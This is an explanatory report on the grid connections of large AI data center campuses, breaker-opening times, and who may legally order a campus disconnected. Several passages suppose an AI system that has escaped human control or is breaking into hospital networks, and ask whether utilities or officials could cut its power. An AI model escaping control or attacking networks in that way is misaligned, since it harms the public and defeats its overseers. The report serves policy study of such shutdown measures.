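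On those figures, opening the breakers at the new substation would have removed about 95 percent of the site's grid supply. The remaining 8 MW would have kept some equipment running, though not a large computing cluster. The additional substation would give the site a third grid connection. If the 142 MW connection then opened, the site would keep roughly half its grid supply. These figures are for 2025, and xAI may have added more since.

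MLGW states in its update that xAI paid for the transmission upgrades and the new substations. However, WREG, a Memphis television station, reported that the utility's chief executive had told the city council before construction that MLGW would reimburse xAI about $24 million in total through a monthly "margin allowance". The update alone could therefore mislead readers about the financing. The owners of the new substations have not been disclosed, though MLGW describes the older 8 MW connection as its own substation. The update gives no connection voltages.

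TVA, MLGW and xAI have signed an agreement that requires xAI to reduce its grid consumption when demand is high. MLGW doesn't say whether it may disconnect the site if xAI fails to comply. xAI might not have to cut computing when it cuts grid consumption. In 2025, it had 150 MW of Tesla batteries as backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. While their charge lasted, the batteries could have replaced all 150 MW that the grid then supplied. xAI had also brought mobile gas turbines to Memphis in 2024, before it received its full grid supply.

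By 2025, xAI had secured another large building near the Mississippi border. MLGW had not begun a connection study there because it had received no final request for electricity, but it was studying whether it could provide more natural gas. A large gas supply would suit on-site generation, though MLGW did not say how xAI planned to use it. MLGW's records therefore cannot show how xAI's later sites around Memphis and Southaven connect to the grid, especially any served by another utility.

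### West Texas campuses without a utility connection

Developers have announced nearly 60 data center projects with gas plants behind the meter since the start of 2025, according to Cleanview's *Scoop*. Their combined capacity is 90 GW. "Behind the meter" means the generator is on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Such a site may still have a grid connection, as Stargate Abilene does. GW Ranch and Project Kilby, both planned for the Pecos area of West Texas, would start without a grid connection.

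GW Ranch began as a project of the developer Pacifico Energy. In August 2025, the company promised 1 GW of off-grid power in 2028 and 5 GW in 2030 (Pacifico Energy, 2025). It planned two independent gas pipelines, 1.8 GW of battery storage and two more generating units than the load would require. Its announcement gave two different reliability targets, "five nines" (99.999 percent) and more than 99.99 percent, which allow up to about 5 and 53 minutes without power a year, respectively.

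Amazon confirmed on August 7, 2026, that it was behind the project. It told Cleanview that it had acquired the site and would buy power from the plant. AFP's *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centers* (2026) describes Amazon as financing the plant and Pacifico Energy as developing it. Neither the company that will own the plant once it runs nor the owner of the substation that will supply the data centers has been publicly identified.

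The headline size of 7.65 GW is the maximum combined rating of the 35 turbines listed in the air permit, or about 219 MW each. Cleanview later clarified that the same permit lists a nominal delivered output of 5 GW, which matches Pacifico Energy's original plan. The extra capacity allows for turbines being out of service, and gas turbines also produce less in hot weather.

In Project Kilby, Chevron subsidiary Energy Forge One would develop the plant and sell its power to a data center that Microsoft operates. BIC Magazine's *Chevron signs 20-year power agreement with Microsoft* puts the plant at 2.67 GW. Microsoft's campus would provide about 2 GW of data center capacity, according to Chemical Processing's *Chevron Plans 2.67-GW West Texas Power Facility for Microsoft Data Center*. The extra 670 MW could cover cooling, if the 2 GW counts only computing equipment, or make up for turbines that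 are out for repairs.

On June 22, the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft and Chevron sign 20-year power deal for Texas data center* (2026) reported an interview in which Jeff Gustavson, Chevron's president of New Energies, said the project would neither draw from the grid nor involve a local utility. Lee's *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* (2026) reported the same day that the plant would not "initially" connect to the grid. Amazon similarly describes GW Ranch as designed to move to grid service when a connection becomes available. "Off-grid" may therefore describe only the early years of both campuses.

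Until then, the important boundary at Kilby would lie between Chevron's plant and Microsoft's data center. Each company would probably have breakers on its own side, as a utility and its customer do at a point of interconnection. The companies have not said publicly where that boundary is or who may open the breakers there. Someone could also cut the supply by shutting down the generators or shutting off their gas, but the plant will have many generators, so stopping one would remove only part of the supply.

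The number of generators varies widely by campus. Chevron and its partner, the investment fund Engine No. 1, have committed to seven large GE Vernova turbines for Kilby and will add smaller units from another manufacturer. The permit for GW Ranch lists 35 turbines. The plant for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus in Shackelford County would have 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Each engine would supply about 4 MW, less than 0.2 percent of the total.

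Vantage Data Centers is building Stargate Frontier, and the power company VoltaGrid holds the permit for the engines. VoltaGrid's earlier permit covered only 210 engines and 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. Cleanview does not report whether the campus will also have a grid connection. A large plant does not rule one out. AFP reports that a planned 9.2 GW plant in Ohio, involving the investor SoftBank, would both supply a data center and connect to the grid.

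### Status in November 2026

Neither West Texas campus had started operating. Amazon had filed construction permits for three data center buildings at GW Ranch by early August, and Cleanview found evidence of land clearing in satellite images. The gas plant received its air permit in January 2026.

Kilby was less advanced. Texas environmental commissioners were due to vote on December 16, 2026, on requests for a hearing about the plant. Chevron had not yet made its final investment decision, which it expected by the end of the year, and planned to deliver the first power in 2028.

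Texas had recently resumed approving gas plants for data centers after a two-month pause. Cleanview counted about 26 GW of permitted on-site gas for data centers in the state, including the new Stargate Frontier permit. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had promised during her campaign to pause data center permits until the state adopted new safeguards, but she said she could not stop projects that already had permits. By that account, a pause would not stop GW Ranch or Stargate Frontier. It could still affect Kilby if the state did not issue that project's permit before she took office on January 19, 2027.

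### Comparing the six campuses

In the table, "not public" means none of the filings, company statements or news reports described above gives the information. "None at first" means the campus would open without a grid connection.

| Campus | Utility and voltage | Grid stations or lines | Owner of switching station | Owner of campus substation | On-site generation | Capacity and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
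| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | AEP Texas; 138 kV and 345 kV | Two campus substations; number of lines not confirmed | Not public | Lancium, according to Baxtel | 300 MW gas plant (360 MW in permit documents); 62 diesel generators | 618 MW of IT power, September 2026 |
| Abilene expansion (Microsoft) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | 900 MW planned, with batteries | None operating, July 2026; 672 MW of IT power planned for late 2027 |
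| Colossus, first Memphis site (xAI) | MLGW, supplied by TVA; voltage not public | Two substations in 2025, with another under construction | Not public | MLGW for the older 8 MW connection; not public for the new ones | 150 MW of batteries in 2025; mobile gas turbines from 2024 | 150 MW of grid supply, 2025; 300 MW requested |
| GW Ranch (Amazon) | None at first | None at first | None at first | Not public | 5 GW nominal output, up to 7.65 GW nameplate | Land clearing, August 2026; first 1 GW planned for 2028 |
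| Project Kilby (Microsoft) | None at first | None at first | None at first | Not public | 2.67 GW planned | Awaiting investment decision, November 2026; about 2 GW planned |
| Stargate Frontier (OpenAI) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | 2,582 MW of gas engines permitted | Under construction, November 2026 |

A control room at AEP or MLGW could probably cut the grid supply to the campus it serves, though the public cannot confirm which breakers it would use. At GW Ranch and Kilby, a request to cut power would have to go to the companies on the site, because there would be no utility to ask. The missing ownership details matter most at those two campuses, since the power's seller and buyer may be the only parties able to open a breaker.

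If GW Ranch connected to the grid later, it would have a utility breaker but would not depend on the grid, because Amazon would still have a plant designed to carry the whole load. The gas plant at Stargate Abilene, by contrast, could supply less than half of the computing equipment delivered by September 2026. Opening the breakers could therefore have very different effects at two campuses, even if their switching stations were of the same kind and had the same owner.

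## How a high-voltage breaker is opened and how long it takes

A high-voltage breaker interrupts current within two or three cycles of the grid's alternating current, or a few hundredths of a second. Disconnecting a campus usually takes much longer, because most of the time passes before the breaker receives the command to open. A protective relay sends that command almost as soon as it detects a fault. A control-room operator may need anywhere from a minute to most of an hour, depending on how much of the work is already done. A crew has to travel to the station first.

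### Inside the breaker

All three routes normally lead to the trip coil, a small electromagnet in the breaker's operating mechanism. The trip signal sends current through the coil, which releases a latch, and a spring then pulls the contacts apart.

When the contacts part, current continues to flow through an arc, a channel of hot gas between them. Alternating current at 60 Hz falls to zero 120 times a second as it changes direction, and the arc goes out at one of these moments if the gas insulates well enough to keep it from striking again. GE Vernova's brochure *Dead Tank Circuit Breakers* (2025) describes a design in which the arc's heat helps compress the gas that extinguishes it, so the breaker's spring needs to supply less energy.

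Siemens' *8DJH*, a manual for medium-voltage switchgear, defines three intervals. Opening time runs from the command until the contacts have separated in all three phases, one for each conductor. Arcing time runs from the start of the first arc until the end of the last one. Break time runs from the command until the arc goes out in the last phase. The last phase matters at 345 kV because GE Vernova's breakers for that voltage have a separate mechanism for each phase, so one phase could stick while the other two open.

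GE Vernova rates the break time at two cycles, or 33 milliseconds, for the class of breaker used at 345 kV, and at three cycles, or 50 milliseconds, for the class used at 138 kV. Hitachi Energy's *Dead Tank Circuit Breaker up to 420 kV* also lists two cycles, and its *Dead Tank Circuit Breakers up to 170 kV* lists three. At Stargate Abilene, which has substations at both voltages, the slower breakers would finish only about 17 milliseconds after the faster ones.

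The control room then needs to know whether the breaker opened. Small auxiliary contacts, moved by the breaker's mechanism, indicate its position. Engineers consider these contacts less reliable than the rest of a breaker-failure scheme, according to *Summary of Revision, IEEE C37.119-2016* (Whittaker, Mulawarman and colleagues), a working group's account of the industry guide on breaker failure. An operator would therefore also check that the current had dropped to zero in all three phases.

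Zero current alone doesn't confirm that a breaker is open, because a data center running on its own batteries and generators may draw nothing through a closed breaker. The operator needs both an open position signal and zero current. Voltage on the campus side is a poor test because on-site generation can keep that side live after the breaker opens.

### When a relay trips the breaker

A relay compares its measurements with its limits many times a second and trips the breaker without asking anyone. Assume that it takes one cycle to recognize a severe fault and send the signal. With a two-cycle breaker, the total at 60 Hz is

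(1 + 2) / 60 = 3/60 of a second = 50 milliseconds.

With a three-cycle breaker, the total is 4/60 of a second, or about 67 milliseconds.

Measurements from a real event fit this estimate. On July 10, 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused six faults in 82 seconds on a 230 kV line in the eastern United States. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports that the shortest fault lasted 42 milliseconds and the longest 66. The longest lasted almost exactly as long as a one-cycle relay and a three-cycle breaker would take to clear a fault. In the shortest, the relay took less than a cycle or the breaker opened faster than its rating.

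Six faults occurred because automatic controls kept reclosing the breakers while the arrester was still faulty. The second fault began about half a second after the first. A relay trip may therefore last only a moment, and a lasting disconnection requires a person or another relay to block automatic reclosing.

Some relays take longer than one cycle because engineers delay them so that a breaker closer to the fault can act first. Others, such as the underfrequency and undervoltage relays that TNMP may use on large customers, respond to conditions other than a short circuit. Relays respond only to what they measure, so someone who wants to shut down a healthy campus for another reason has to send a command.

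### When a control room sends the command

To open a breaker through SCADA, an operator selects it on a diagram of the station, checks the selection and confirms the command. A controller at the station receives the command and energizes the breaker's trip coil. The operator's screen then shows the breaker's position and current.

Opening one breaker by remote command takes seconds when the communication link is working. Suppose the operator spends 15 seconds on each breaker, including the check afterward. Disconnecting the campus on the six-breaker ring described earlier takes four commands, or about a minute. The four breakers' combined operating time is about 0.13 seconds of that.

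The campus would lose power in large steps during that minute. If the operator opens breakers 1 and 3 first, campus circuits F1 and F2 lose their supply together when the second breaker opens, and the grid loses 500 MW of load at once. Opening breakers 4 and 6 does the same to F3 and F4. If the campus's circuits are connected downstream, most of the load might stay on until the fourth breaker opens. An operator with time would ask the site to reduce its load first, so that the grid's frequency and voltage hardly change when the breakers open.

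The utility's SCADA system may not be connected to the customer's main breakers. Parties in Texas disagree about whether large loads should have to provide remotely controlled breakers. TNMP requires its customers to maintain working communications with its dispatcher, so the control room can call the site and ask staff to open a breaker. The call adds minutes, plus the time staff take to agree and act.

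### When a worker opens it at the station

Someone may have to go to the station if the communication link fails or the breaker has no remote control. Transmission stations often have no staff on duty. A crew 30 miles away, averaging 45 miles an hour, needs 40 minutes to get there, or longer if it is on another job or the roads are bad.

On arrival, the crew contacts the control room, confirms which breaker to open and checks its label. A worker then operates a control switch at the station, which energizes the trip coil. The breaker opens in the same two or three cycles. The crew reports the result and moves on to the next breaker.

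A gigawatt campus may have its own electrical staff on site day and night. If they had authority over the customer-side main breakers, they could reach the campus substation and open the breakers within minutes.

### When the breaker fails to open

Whittaker and colleagues distinguish two main failures. A breaker may fail to trip, so its contacts never open, or its contacts may open but fail to clear the current because the arc keeps burning. Utilities often give each breaker two trip coils on separate circuits to reduce the risk that it fails to trip, but a second coil does not help if the arc keeps burning.

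When a relay signals a breaker to open, it also starts a timer. If current is still flowing through the breaker when the timer runs out, breaker-failure protection trips the neighboring breakers and prevents them from closing again. Some schemes first send the original breaker a second trip signal, because each extra breaker that opens may disconnect equipment that was working properly.

The breaker-failure timer typically runs for 6 to 12 cycles, which gives a slow but working breaker time to finish opening. Adding one cycle for the first relay and two for the neighboring breakers brings the total to 9 to 15 cycles, or 150 to 250 milliseconds. Auxiliary relays and any signal to another station add a little more. A failed breaker makes an automatic disconnection three to five times slower, but still well under a second.

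If a breaker in a ring fails to open, opening the neighboring breakers may not be enough to clear the fault. In the six-breaker example, a fault on campus circuit F1 should open breakers 1 and 2. If breaker 1 sticks, grid line L1 continues to feed the fault. Breaker-failure protection opens breaker 6, on the other side of L1, but current can still arrive from the far end of the line, so the breakers there have to open too. L2 can then supply the other three campus circuits, so the campus loses 250 MW and one of its two grid lines.

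Utilities prefer to open the far end with a direct transfer trip, a signal that tells the breakers at the other station to open. *Case Study* (Mulawarman, Arndt and colleagues, 2025) reports that two Minnesota utilities, Xcel Energy and Great River Energy, require duplicate transfer-trip equipment on lines at 345 kV and above. The signal also blocks reclosing at the far end, so the line is not re-energized while the stuck breaker still connects it to the fault.

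Without a communication channel, a relay at the far station can detect the fault from its own measurements and open its breakers after a delay. In one lower-voltage arrangement that Mulawarman and colleagues discuss, this takes 14 to 30 cycles, or up to half a second. Remote backup costs less and can cover other equipment failures at the local station. But it is less selective, and Mulawarman and colleagues note that such relays have contributed to major blackouts by tripping when they shouldn't have.

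This automatic backup may not help with a deliberate disconnection. Mulawarman and colleagues explain that control operations typically do not start breaker-failure logic, because utilities don't want to trip healthy neighboring equipment when there is no fault. Engineers also prefer to set the current detector so that ordinary load does not trigger it, though they cannot always do so. A breaker that sticks while carrying only a campus's normal current might therefore not trigger the backup.

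If an operator commands breakers 1, 3, 4 and 6 to open but breaker 1 stays closed, half the campus (F1 and F2) remains on until the operator notices and responds. The operator could ask the customer to open its own breakers on F1 and F2, which would affect nobody outside the campus. The operator could also have the far end of L1 opened, which would leave the line with no source because breaker 6 is already open, but any other customers tapped off L1 would lose power too. Either choice requires another command and perhaps a call to another company, so a control room could take several minutes to work around a stuck breaker, compared with a fraction of a second for a relay scheme.

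Breakers that connect generators are a partial exception. A generator can be seriously damaged even when little current is flowing, so Whittaker and colleagues explain that its breaker-failure scheme must be able to detect a stuck breaker without relying on current. The revised guide also allows manual trips to start the scheme in some of these cases. A campus with large gas turbines may have this protection on its generator breakers even if the breakers connecting it to the grid do not.

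### The work before the command

Before sending any command, the control room has to identify the right breakers. The standard diagram of the yard may not be enough, because another breaker may be out for maintenance or a temporary connection may have rerouted the current. The operator also has to account for every supply to the campus, including any smaller second one, such as the 138 kV supply at Stargate Abilene.

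The operator then checks how the switching would affect the rest of the grid. Opening the ring's four breakers shifts any power flowing between the two grid lines onto other lines. Software can predict whether those lines would overload, but someone has to run the study and read the results. If the study predicts an overload, the operator must find other breakers to open or rearrange the network before opening these.

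For planned work, the utility writes switching instructions that name each device to operate, in order. A second person usually checks the list. During the job, the control room reads each step to the crew, and the crew repeats it back before acting. Someone with authority must also approve the disconnection, and in an urgent case approval may take longer than all the technical work.

A utility can do much of this preparation in advance by keeping approved instructions for disconnecting a particular campus, already checked against common grid conditions. In an emergency, the operator would then only need to confirm that the switchyard was in its expected state. Without prepared instructions, the operator might spend half an hour or more preparing commands that take a minute to send.

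An event during an Australian heatwave shows why these checks matter. On February 8, 2017, AEMO, the grid operator for eastern Australia, ordered 100 MW of customer load disconnected in South Australia. AEMO's *System Event Report South Australia 8 February 2017* (2017) records that about 300 MW went off. Utility Magazine's *AEMO report explores SA load shedding* reports that the local network company blamed a software error. After 27 minutes, AEMO gave permission to restore the load.

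Two days later, in the second and much smaller mistake, a network company serving the Canberra area disconnected 11 MW that TransGrid, the New South Wales transmission company, had not asked it to disconnect. In both cases the breakers opened successfully, but some were the wrong ones.

### The Tomago smelter, February 10, 2017

On the same day as the Canberra mistake, AEMO ordered part of the Tomago aluminum smelter in New South Wales off the grid and published the times. The smelter has three potlines, which are rows of electrolytic cells that make aluminum. Each potline draws about 290 MW, a little more than one of the 250 MW campus circuits in the ring example.

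AEMO's *System Event Report New South Wales, 10 February 2017* (2017) shows that AEMO and TransGrid discussed possible load shedding at 6:30 am. TransGrid said it would warn the smelter. By 7:00 am, AEMO had identified the smelter as the first load to disconnect, for up to an hour.

At 16:22, a power station producing 408 MW tripped. By 16:30, the lines importing power from neighboring states were above their limits, and AEMO had 30 minutes to make the system secure again. It first tried to get more generation. Another power station received a signal to start, but by 16:50 AEMO had learned that all four units there had failed. At 16:58, AEMO directed TransGrid to disconnect potline 3. The potline was out of service by 17:06, and the system was secure again.

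The decision to disconnect customers came 36 minutes after the loss of the power station, and carrying it out took another 8. Most of the 36 minutes was spent looking for an alternative. The load was disconnected six minutes after the 30-minute target, but AEMO judged that day's actions generally adequate.

The 8 minutes are the better guide to how long a prepared disconnection takes, but AEMO's report doesn't divide them into calls, switching and any gradual reduction in load, or identify who opened the breaker. The Australian Energy Regulator wrote in *Price above $5000/MWh* (2017) that AEMO told TransGrid to "call on" the smelter to take a potline out, which suggests the smelter's own staff did the switching. If so, the 8 minutes include the time taken to pass the instruction through TransGrid to the smelter, much as a grid operator's instruction might pass through a utility to a data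 center.

Restoring power took about as long. AEMO directed TransGrid to return potline 3 to service at 18:01, and it was back at 18:07.

Tomago was better prepared than many sites would be, because it had already been taking its potlines offline in turn that afternoon under an arrangement AEMO had not requested. Potline 2 was still off when the order came. The order also covered only one potline. Disconnecting a whole gigawatt campus could involve more breakers and disturb the grid more, so 8 minutes may be optimistic for a first attempt.

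### The time budget

The table separates the time before the command from the time to carry it out. The relay rows assume a one-cycle relay. The control-room and crew rows are illustrative, use the assumptions given above, and exclude the time needed to get approval.

| How the disconnection happens | Before the command | Carrying it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay and breaker at 345 kV | 17 milliseconds | 33 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds |
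| Relay and breaker at 138 kV | 17 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 67 milliseconds |
| Relay at 345 kV, first breaker fails | 17 milliseconds | 133 to 233 milliseconds, plus auxiliary relays and signals | At least 150 to 250 milliseconds |
| Control room, four breakers, instructions ready | A quick check of the yard | About 1 minute | A few minutes |
| Control room, four breakers, no instructions ready | Half an hour or more | About 1 minute | Half an hour or more |
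| Crew 30 miles away, instructions ready | 40 minutes of driving | Several minutes at the station | 45 minutes or more |
| Tomago potline 3 | 36 minutes from the loss of the power station | 8 minutes | 44 minutes |

A faster breaker would make almost no difference to the times in the last four rows. Instructions prepared in advance and working remote control could save most of an hour.

### From an open breaker to a secured disconnection

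An open breaker stops the current, but another command could close it again, and its contacts sit inside a sealed tank where nobody can see the gap between them. The utility therefore takes further steps before people work on the equipment or when the campus has to stay off for a long time.

Once the breaker is open and the current is zero, an operator or crew opens the disconnect switches beside it. Some of these switches have motors that can be operated remotely, while others need a worker at the handle. Someone then visually checks that all three phases have opened fully, because a blade that has stopped partway could leave one conductor connected.

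In the six-breaker ring, isolating the four open breakers means opening eight disconnect switches, one on each side of each breaker. If each campus circuit has its own switch where it leaves the ring, opening those four switches is enough to isolate the campus. The utility can then close the ring's breakers to restore the path between the two grid lines while the campus stays off.

An open disconnect switch is especially useful at a campus with on-site generation because it adds a second, visible gap that is wider than the breaker's. After a generator separates from the grid, the two drift out of step, and the voltage across the open breaker can approach twice its normal value. Whittaker and colleagues warn that current may then flash across the open contacts. A campus running its own turbines could put the same strain on the breakers that separate it from the grid.

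The next step is lockout and tagout. Workers lock the switches open and disable their motors and remote controls. They tag each device with the name of the person in charge and a warning not to operate it. That person must release the equipment before anyone may close it. When a utility and a customer both have crews working, each normally applies its own locks or tags, and the equipment stays out of service until both have released it.

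Where people will touch the conductors, workers test that no voltage remains, then ground the conductors by connecting them to the earth with heavy cables. Grounding drains any voltage that nearby live lines induce in the isolated circuit, and it protects the crew if someone energizes the circuit by mistake. Workers must remove the cables before power returns, because closing a breaker with them in place would cause a short circuit, and the relays would open the breaker again within a few cycles.

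## Who may order the connection opened

Three groups can open a high-voltage breaker at a gigawatt campus: the operators in the utility's control room, the utility's field crews, and the staff or contractors who run the customer's own substation. Grid operators, regulators and government officials have to go through one of these groups, and whether they can compel the disconnection depends on their reason. A grid operator facing a shortage of electricity can order utilities to disconnect customers within minutes. Officials who wanted a campus disconnected because of what its AI systems were doing would have no comparable power, and would probably need a court order if the companies refused.

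### From the control desk outward

In a grid emergency, the operator at a utility's transmission desk normally has authority to open the grid-side breakers without prior approval and explain the decision afterward, because an overloaded line may fail before the operator can reach a manager. Planned switching needs someone else's approval beforehand. Field crews take their orders from the operator's control room.

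Staff at the campus substation take orders from whichever company has operating control there. The utility's control room can ask them to open the customer-side main breakers, but they have to comply only if the connection agreement requires it.

A grid operator supervises the utility control rooms across its region, usually in two roles under NERC's rules. As reliability coordinator, it has the highest authority over the reliable operation of the high-voltage grid and can act to prevent or end an emergency. As balancing authority, it keeps generation and demand equal. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) defines both roles and notes that every area has exactly one reliability coordinator, so a utility should not receive conflicting instructions from two of them.

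PJM holds both roles. It is also the transmission operator for its region under NERC's rules, according to its *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), a June 27 letter to the Energy Secretary. But the utilities' control rooms do the switching. In an emergency, PJM tells each utility how many megawatts to take off the grid, and the utility decides which breakers to open.

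An instruction of this kind specifies how much load to shed and lets the utility choose which customers to disconnect. A utility told to shed 300 MW might rotate outages among ordinary feeders and leave a data center on. Disconnecting a particular campus takes a more specific instruction, like the one AEMO gave for a single potline at the Tomago smelter.

FERC approves the reliability standards and the tariffs for interstate transmission, and a state utility commission usually approves the retail tariff under which a campus buys its power. Either can order a utility to change how it treats a customer, but the process is slow because it normally involves written filings and often a hearing. The Energy Secretary can issue an emergency order within a day of a request. A governor's powers depend on state law. Texas has rules specifically for disconnecting large loads. A court can order a company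 to shut its equipment down, but only after someone brings a case.

| Who | Can they open a breaker? | Whom they would instruct | Usual grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility control-room operator | Yes, on the grid side | Field crews; campus staff, by phone | Faults, overloads, planned work, or a grid operator's instruction |
| Campus substation staff | Yes, on the customer's side | Nobody | An instruction from the company with operating control |
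| Grid operator | Normally no | Utility control rooms | A shortage of supply, or lines at risk of overloading |
| FERC or a state commission | No | Utilities and grid operators | Enforcing the rules and tariffs it oversees |
| Energy Secretary | No | Grid operators, utilities and owners of generators | An electricity emergency |
| Governor | No | Depends on state law | A declared state emergency |
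| Court | No | Any company within its jurisdiction | A legal claim that someone has brought |

### The duty to follow operating instructions

An operating instruction is a real-time command from grid staff to change or preserve the state of equipment, such as an order to open a breaker. NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3* requires balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution providers to comply with every such instruction from their transmission operator. They may refuse only if the action "cannot be physically implemented" or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.

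A utility could therefore refuse to open a breaker that had lost the gas it needs to interrupt current, or to take an action that would endanger a crew. It could not refuse because of lost revenue or a customer's objection. NERC's newer *TOP-001-6* keeps the same grounds for refusal. It requires a company that cannot comply to tell the transmission operator, and to keep a copy of the safety, equipment or legal requirement as evidence.

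A companion standard, IRO-001, imposes the same duty one level up, with the same exceptions, on utilities and others that receive instructions from a reliability coordinator. In the version that NERC filed for approval in 2015, disobeying an instruction that could lawfully and safely be followed is always a violation of the most severe grade.

Both standards exist to keep the grid reliable. If swings in a campus's load endangered other customers, an instruction to disconnect the campus would clearly qualify as an operating instruction. An instruction to disconnect it because its AI system had escaped human control would serve a different purpose. The utility could doubt that this was an operating instruction, and it could cite its duty to serve the customer under a state-approved tariff as a regulatory requirement.

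TOP-001's list of companies that must obey does not include customers. A data center that only buys power is not a balancing authority, a generator operator or a distribution provider. Large computing loads were also unlikely to be on NERC's register as a class in mid-2026, because NERC had not yet approved a definition of a large load. PJM (2026) noted this in a June draft of its emergency procedures and treated "large loads" and "data centers" as the same thing until NERC supplied a definition. PJM's June 27 letter set its own threshold of 50 MW at each delivery point or point of interconnection, which PJM said it might change.

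The duty therefore reaches most campuses through their utilities. A utility that owns a suitable breaker can carry out the instruction itself. If the only suitable breaker belongs to the customer, the utility has to rely on the connection agreement to make the customer open it.

A company that runs a large on-site gas plant connected to the grid may have to register as a generator operator and would then have to follow instructions about the plant. NERC's standards would probably not apply to GW Ranch or Project Kilby until those campuses connected to the grid.

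### When a utility may disconnect a customer

Without an instruction from the grid operator, a utility needs grounds in its retail tariff or its contract with the customer to disconnect the customer. Tariffs differ between utilities and states, but they generally treat hazards differently from disputes. A utility can usually disconnect a customer immediately if the customer's wiring or equipment endangers people or property, if the customer's load disturbs the supply to others, or if someone has tampered with the meter. It can also interrupt service in a system emergency.

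A utility must normally give written notice before disconnecting a customer for non-payment or breach of contract. The notice period gives the customer time to pay, fix the problem or complain to the state commission, which may keep the power on while it considers the dispute. A contract for a large campus may have its own procedure, with security deposits and more time to fix a breach.

An AI emergency fits poorly under either heading. In tariffs, danger usually means an electrical hazard, such as a damaged transformer or an unsafe connection. A campus whose software was breaking into hospital networks could have safe wiring and a paid bill. The utility might argue that "danger to people or property" covers any danger the customer causes, but that would be a new reading of the clause, and the customer could sue for damages if a court later found that the utility had no right to disconnect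 it. A great deal of money would be at stake. At an illustrative $50 per megawatt-hour, a campus drawing a steady gigawatt pays about $36 million a month for energy alone, and the computing it supports may earn far more.

Regulators can approve grounds for cutting a campus's power in advance. PJM has proposed emergency curtailment rules for new large loads that enter service after June 1, 2027. According to Power Magazine, they would cover sites with a peak of at least 50 MW, in some cases counting affiliated facilities within a mile. Before cutting these customers, PJM would call on available generation, buy demand reductions in the market, and cut some power trades without guaranteed delivery. PJM asked FERC to approve the rules by October 12, 2026. They would make it easier to curtail a new campus during a shortage but would not help an official who wanted it off for another reason.

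### Federal emergency orders in 2026

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary direct the grid in an emergency. The Department of Energy (2023) quoted its terms in a notice about severe winter weather in PJM's region. The Secretary may act on a complaint or without one, and "with or without notice, hearing or report." An order may require temporary connections of facilities, and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity.

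The Department of Energy began using this power in January 2026 to get data centers' backup generators running, starting with an order for ERCOT. The department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) page lists an order for PJM in effect from January 26 to January 31. PJM notified the owners of backup generators on January 29 in its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026).

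Hot weather led the Department of Energy to issue more orders. The May order for PJM lasted from May 18 to May 20. PJM received another at the end of June, and *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) extended the authority to July 7. The department issued PJM a further order on July 14. It issued a similar order to Southwest Power Pool on July 20, which expired the next day. Southwest Power Pool received another on July 26, set to expire on August 3.

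These orders let the grid operator direct backup generation to run as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 energy emergency alert. Level 3 is the highest alert level and means that firm load shed is imminent or under way. The May and July 3 orders for PJM also require the generators to operate when PJM calls on them, but exempt those that serve hospitals, emergency call centers, water treatment plants, defense sites and other critical needs.

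On May 17, PJM also asked that the Secretary's order "expressly allow" utilities to disconnect data centers so that the sites would transfer automatically to backup power. The May 18 order contains no such clause, but it authorizes PJM to call on utilities to implement the order "as needed." PJM softened its request in a June 27 letter, asking the Secretary to make clear that utilities could take "lawful actions," including disconnecting large loads. The July 3 order also leaves out disconnection.

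A utility could reasonably read "implement this order as needed" to cover opening a breaker at a site whose generators were ready to take over. Its case would be weaker if the site had no working backup, because the orders are about running generators. The utility could then wait for PJM to order firm load shed, which NERC's emergency standard already requires transmission operators to be able to carry out.

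In April, PJM (2026) asked how many megawatts could move to backup power immediately, within 30 minutes, within an hour or more slowly, and scheduled a drill for May 19. On June 24, its members approved a new procedure for moving large loads to backup power, effective immediately. During the warning stage, PJM and the utilities work out how much load could move in each area. PJM then issues an "action," and large loads must be prepared to move to backup generation within 15 minutes of it, according to the American Public Power Association.

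The message passes through several companies in those 15 minutes. In the June draft, PJM calls all the affected transmission owners at once and tells them how much load to cut. They contact the local distribution companies and electricity suppliers, which contact the data centers. In some places the draft has utilities disconnect the sites, and in others they only coordinate a change that the sites make themselves. One note describes utilities opening the connection through SCADA, or sending staff to open equipment by hand where they lack remote control. A crew with a 40-minute drive would miss the deadline unless the utility had sent it to the station during the warning.

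The same draft shows that some utilities were unsure which customers the procedure covered. A commenter labeled DLC, probably the Pittsburgh utility Duquesne Light, asked what counted as a large load and proposed a table of the megawatts each utility could move. PJM declined to include the table because it expected the amounts to change with every event.

PJM came close to using the procedure during the evening peak on July 2, when conditions "nearly compelled" it to call on the generators, according to the July 3 order.

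If PJM had called on the data centers, they were meant to keep their computers running on their own generators. PJM said it wanted them to use these "rather than grid power" to free electricity for homes. The orders are therefore a poor precedent for stopping an AI system. They show that the federal government can get a campus off the grid quickly if the campus has another source of power.

The best argument that the Secretary could use section 202(c) to cut a data center's power and keep it off rests on the section's broad wording. Its list of what can cause an emergency ends with "other causes," and the Secretary may direct the "delivery" of electricity in whatever way best meets the emergency. An order to deliver scarce power to homes could imply taking it from a data center. But the causes listed before "other causes" are all shortages of or surges in demand for electricity, and a court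 might decide that the last item has to be something similar. The actions the Secretary may require are also all ways of supplying power, and disconnection is not among them.

A court may have to decide how much the section allows. *The President and the Power Grid*, a 2026 article in the *Michigan Law Review*, criticizes the section's growing use and considers it in light of recent Supreme Court decisions on emergency powers. The article begins with a May 2025 order that, like the 2026 orders, kept electricity flowing, in this case by stopping a Michigan utility from retiring a power plant as planned.

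Congress created a separate power in 2015, in section 215A of the same act. Once the President has identified a grid security emergency, the Secretary can order emergency measures to protect or restore the grid's reliability. This power would be much easier to apply to an AI system that was attacking the grid's controls than to one that was stealing money or breaking into hospital networks.

### The Brown University paper

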